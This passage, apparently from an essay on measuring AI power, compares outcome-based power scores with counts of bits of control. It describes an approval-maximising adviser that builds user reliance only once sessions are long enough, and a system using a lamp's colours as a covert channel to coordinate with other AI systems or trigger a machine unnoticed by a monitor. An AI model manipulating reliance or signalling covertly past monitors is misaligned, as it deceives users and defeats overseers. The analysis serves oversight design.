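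Oberman defends counting the ability to wreck something as much as the ability to help. This may look odd, but he thinks it is correct for measuring a threat. It also fits the dam example, where the adviser's power is entirely the ability to get the gate opened.

Oberman deliberately assumes the worst of the adviser in the person's measure. If the adviser always tells the keeper to do what the keeper would have done anyway, the town stays dry every time, but the guarantee is still 90 because the keeper could not fully resist if the adviser changed its mind. Oberman connects this to the republican idea of freedom, associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, on which people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does. On this view, an assistant that acquires an off switch has reduced people's power even if it never misuses it, though a measure of how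 things have turned out so far would show no change.

Oberman also relates his two measures to older accounts in political science. In 1957 Robert Dahl defined one person's power over another as the extent to which the first can make the second act differently than they otherwise would, and the adviser's measure matches this definition almost exactly. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added the power to keep options out of consideration, which lowers what others can guarantee. Steven Lukes added the power to shape what people want, which Oberman leaves for later work.

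His model also simplifies by assuming that people either follow the advice or ignore it. A real driver might infer from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Someone who uses advice this way can guarantee themselves at least as much as they could in the model, so the model may overstate their loss.

The adviser's power also changes with use. In Oberman's model, some messages build reliance but earn slightly less approval at first, and a user who already relies on the adviser approves of everything more. With the numbers he chose, an adviser that maximises approval never sends such messages in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round sessions. A check at the start of either session would show that the user follows none of the advice and the adviser has no power.

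### Where counting is the better measure

Bits can still be the right unit for some questions about AI systems. A system might use a control to send messages, and Carlsmith's list of dangerous acts includes coordinating secretly with other AI systems. For that purpose, the lamp panel is more dangerous than the gate, regardless of how much people care about its colours. A system that changes the colour once a second can send 36,000 bits in an hour, enough for about 750 words of ordinary text. A gate that moved just as often could send a tenth of that.

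Counting also helps when nobody knows which outcomes matter. A scale of stakes covers only the harms that its designers thought of. If one of the 1,024 colours is a signal that starts another machine, a monitor that treats the lamp as decoration will rate it at 1 until after the signal has been sent. A count of 10 bits shows that the system has many distinguishable ways to affect whatever is watching the lamp, though it doesn't reveal the signal.

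People can agree on the count without agreeing about values. Two governments that disagree about whether a flood is worse than a drought can still agree that a gate has two positions. They must also agree on which outcomes count as different, but they can often settle that by looking at the control and at who or what can observe it. Heitzig and Potham similarly rely on information about the world's structure rather than its meaning, because they think an AI system can infer structure more robustly. In a small model with known probabilities, a computer can calculate empowerment without surveying anyone's preferences.

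A POWER score can also reflect good fortune, which doesn't affect a count of bits. Someone in a dry town with a locked gate and no switch has 0 bits of control, however pleasant the town is.

A reading of exactly zero bits is informative for all three purposes, because a system whose actions make no difference to anything the model includes has no control over it, whatever the stakes. The significance of a reading just above zero depends on the stakes. Suppose a monitor is meant to keep a system's steering gain below 1. By the bound on steering gain, it can ignore the bits if the stakes are 1, but if the stakes are 100, it has to keep the system below about 0.0003 bits. So even a monitor that measures only bits needs an estimate of the stakes to decide when to raise an alarm.
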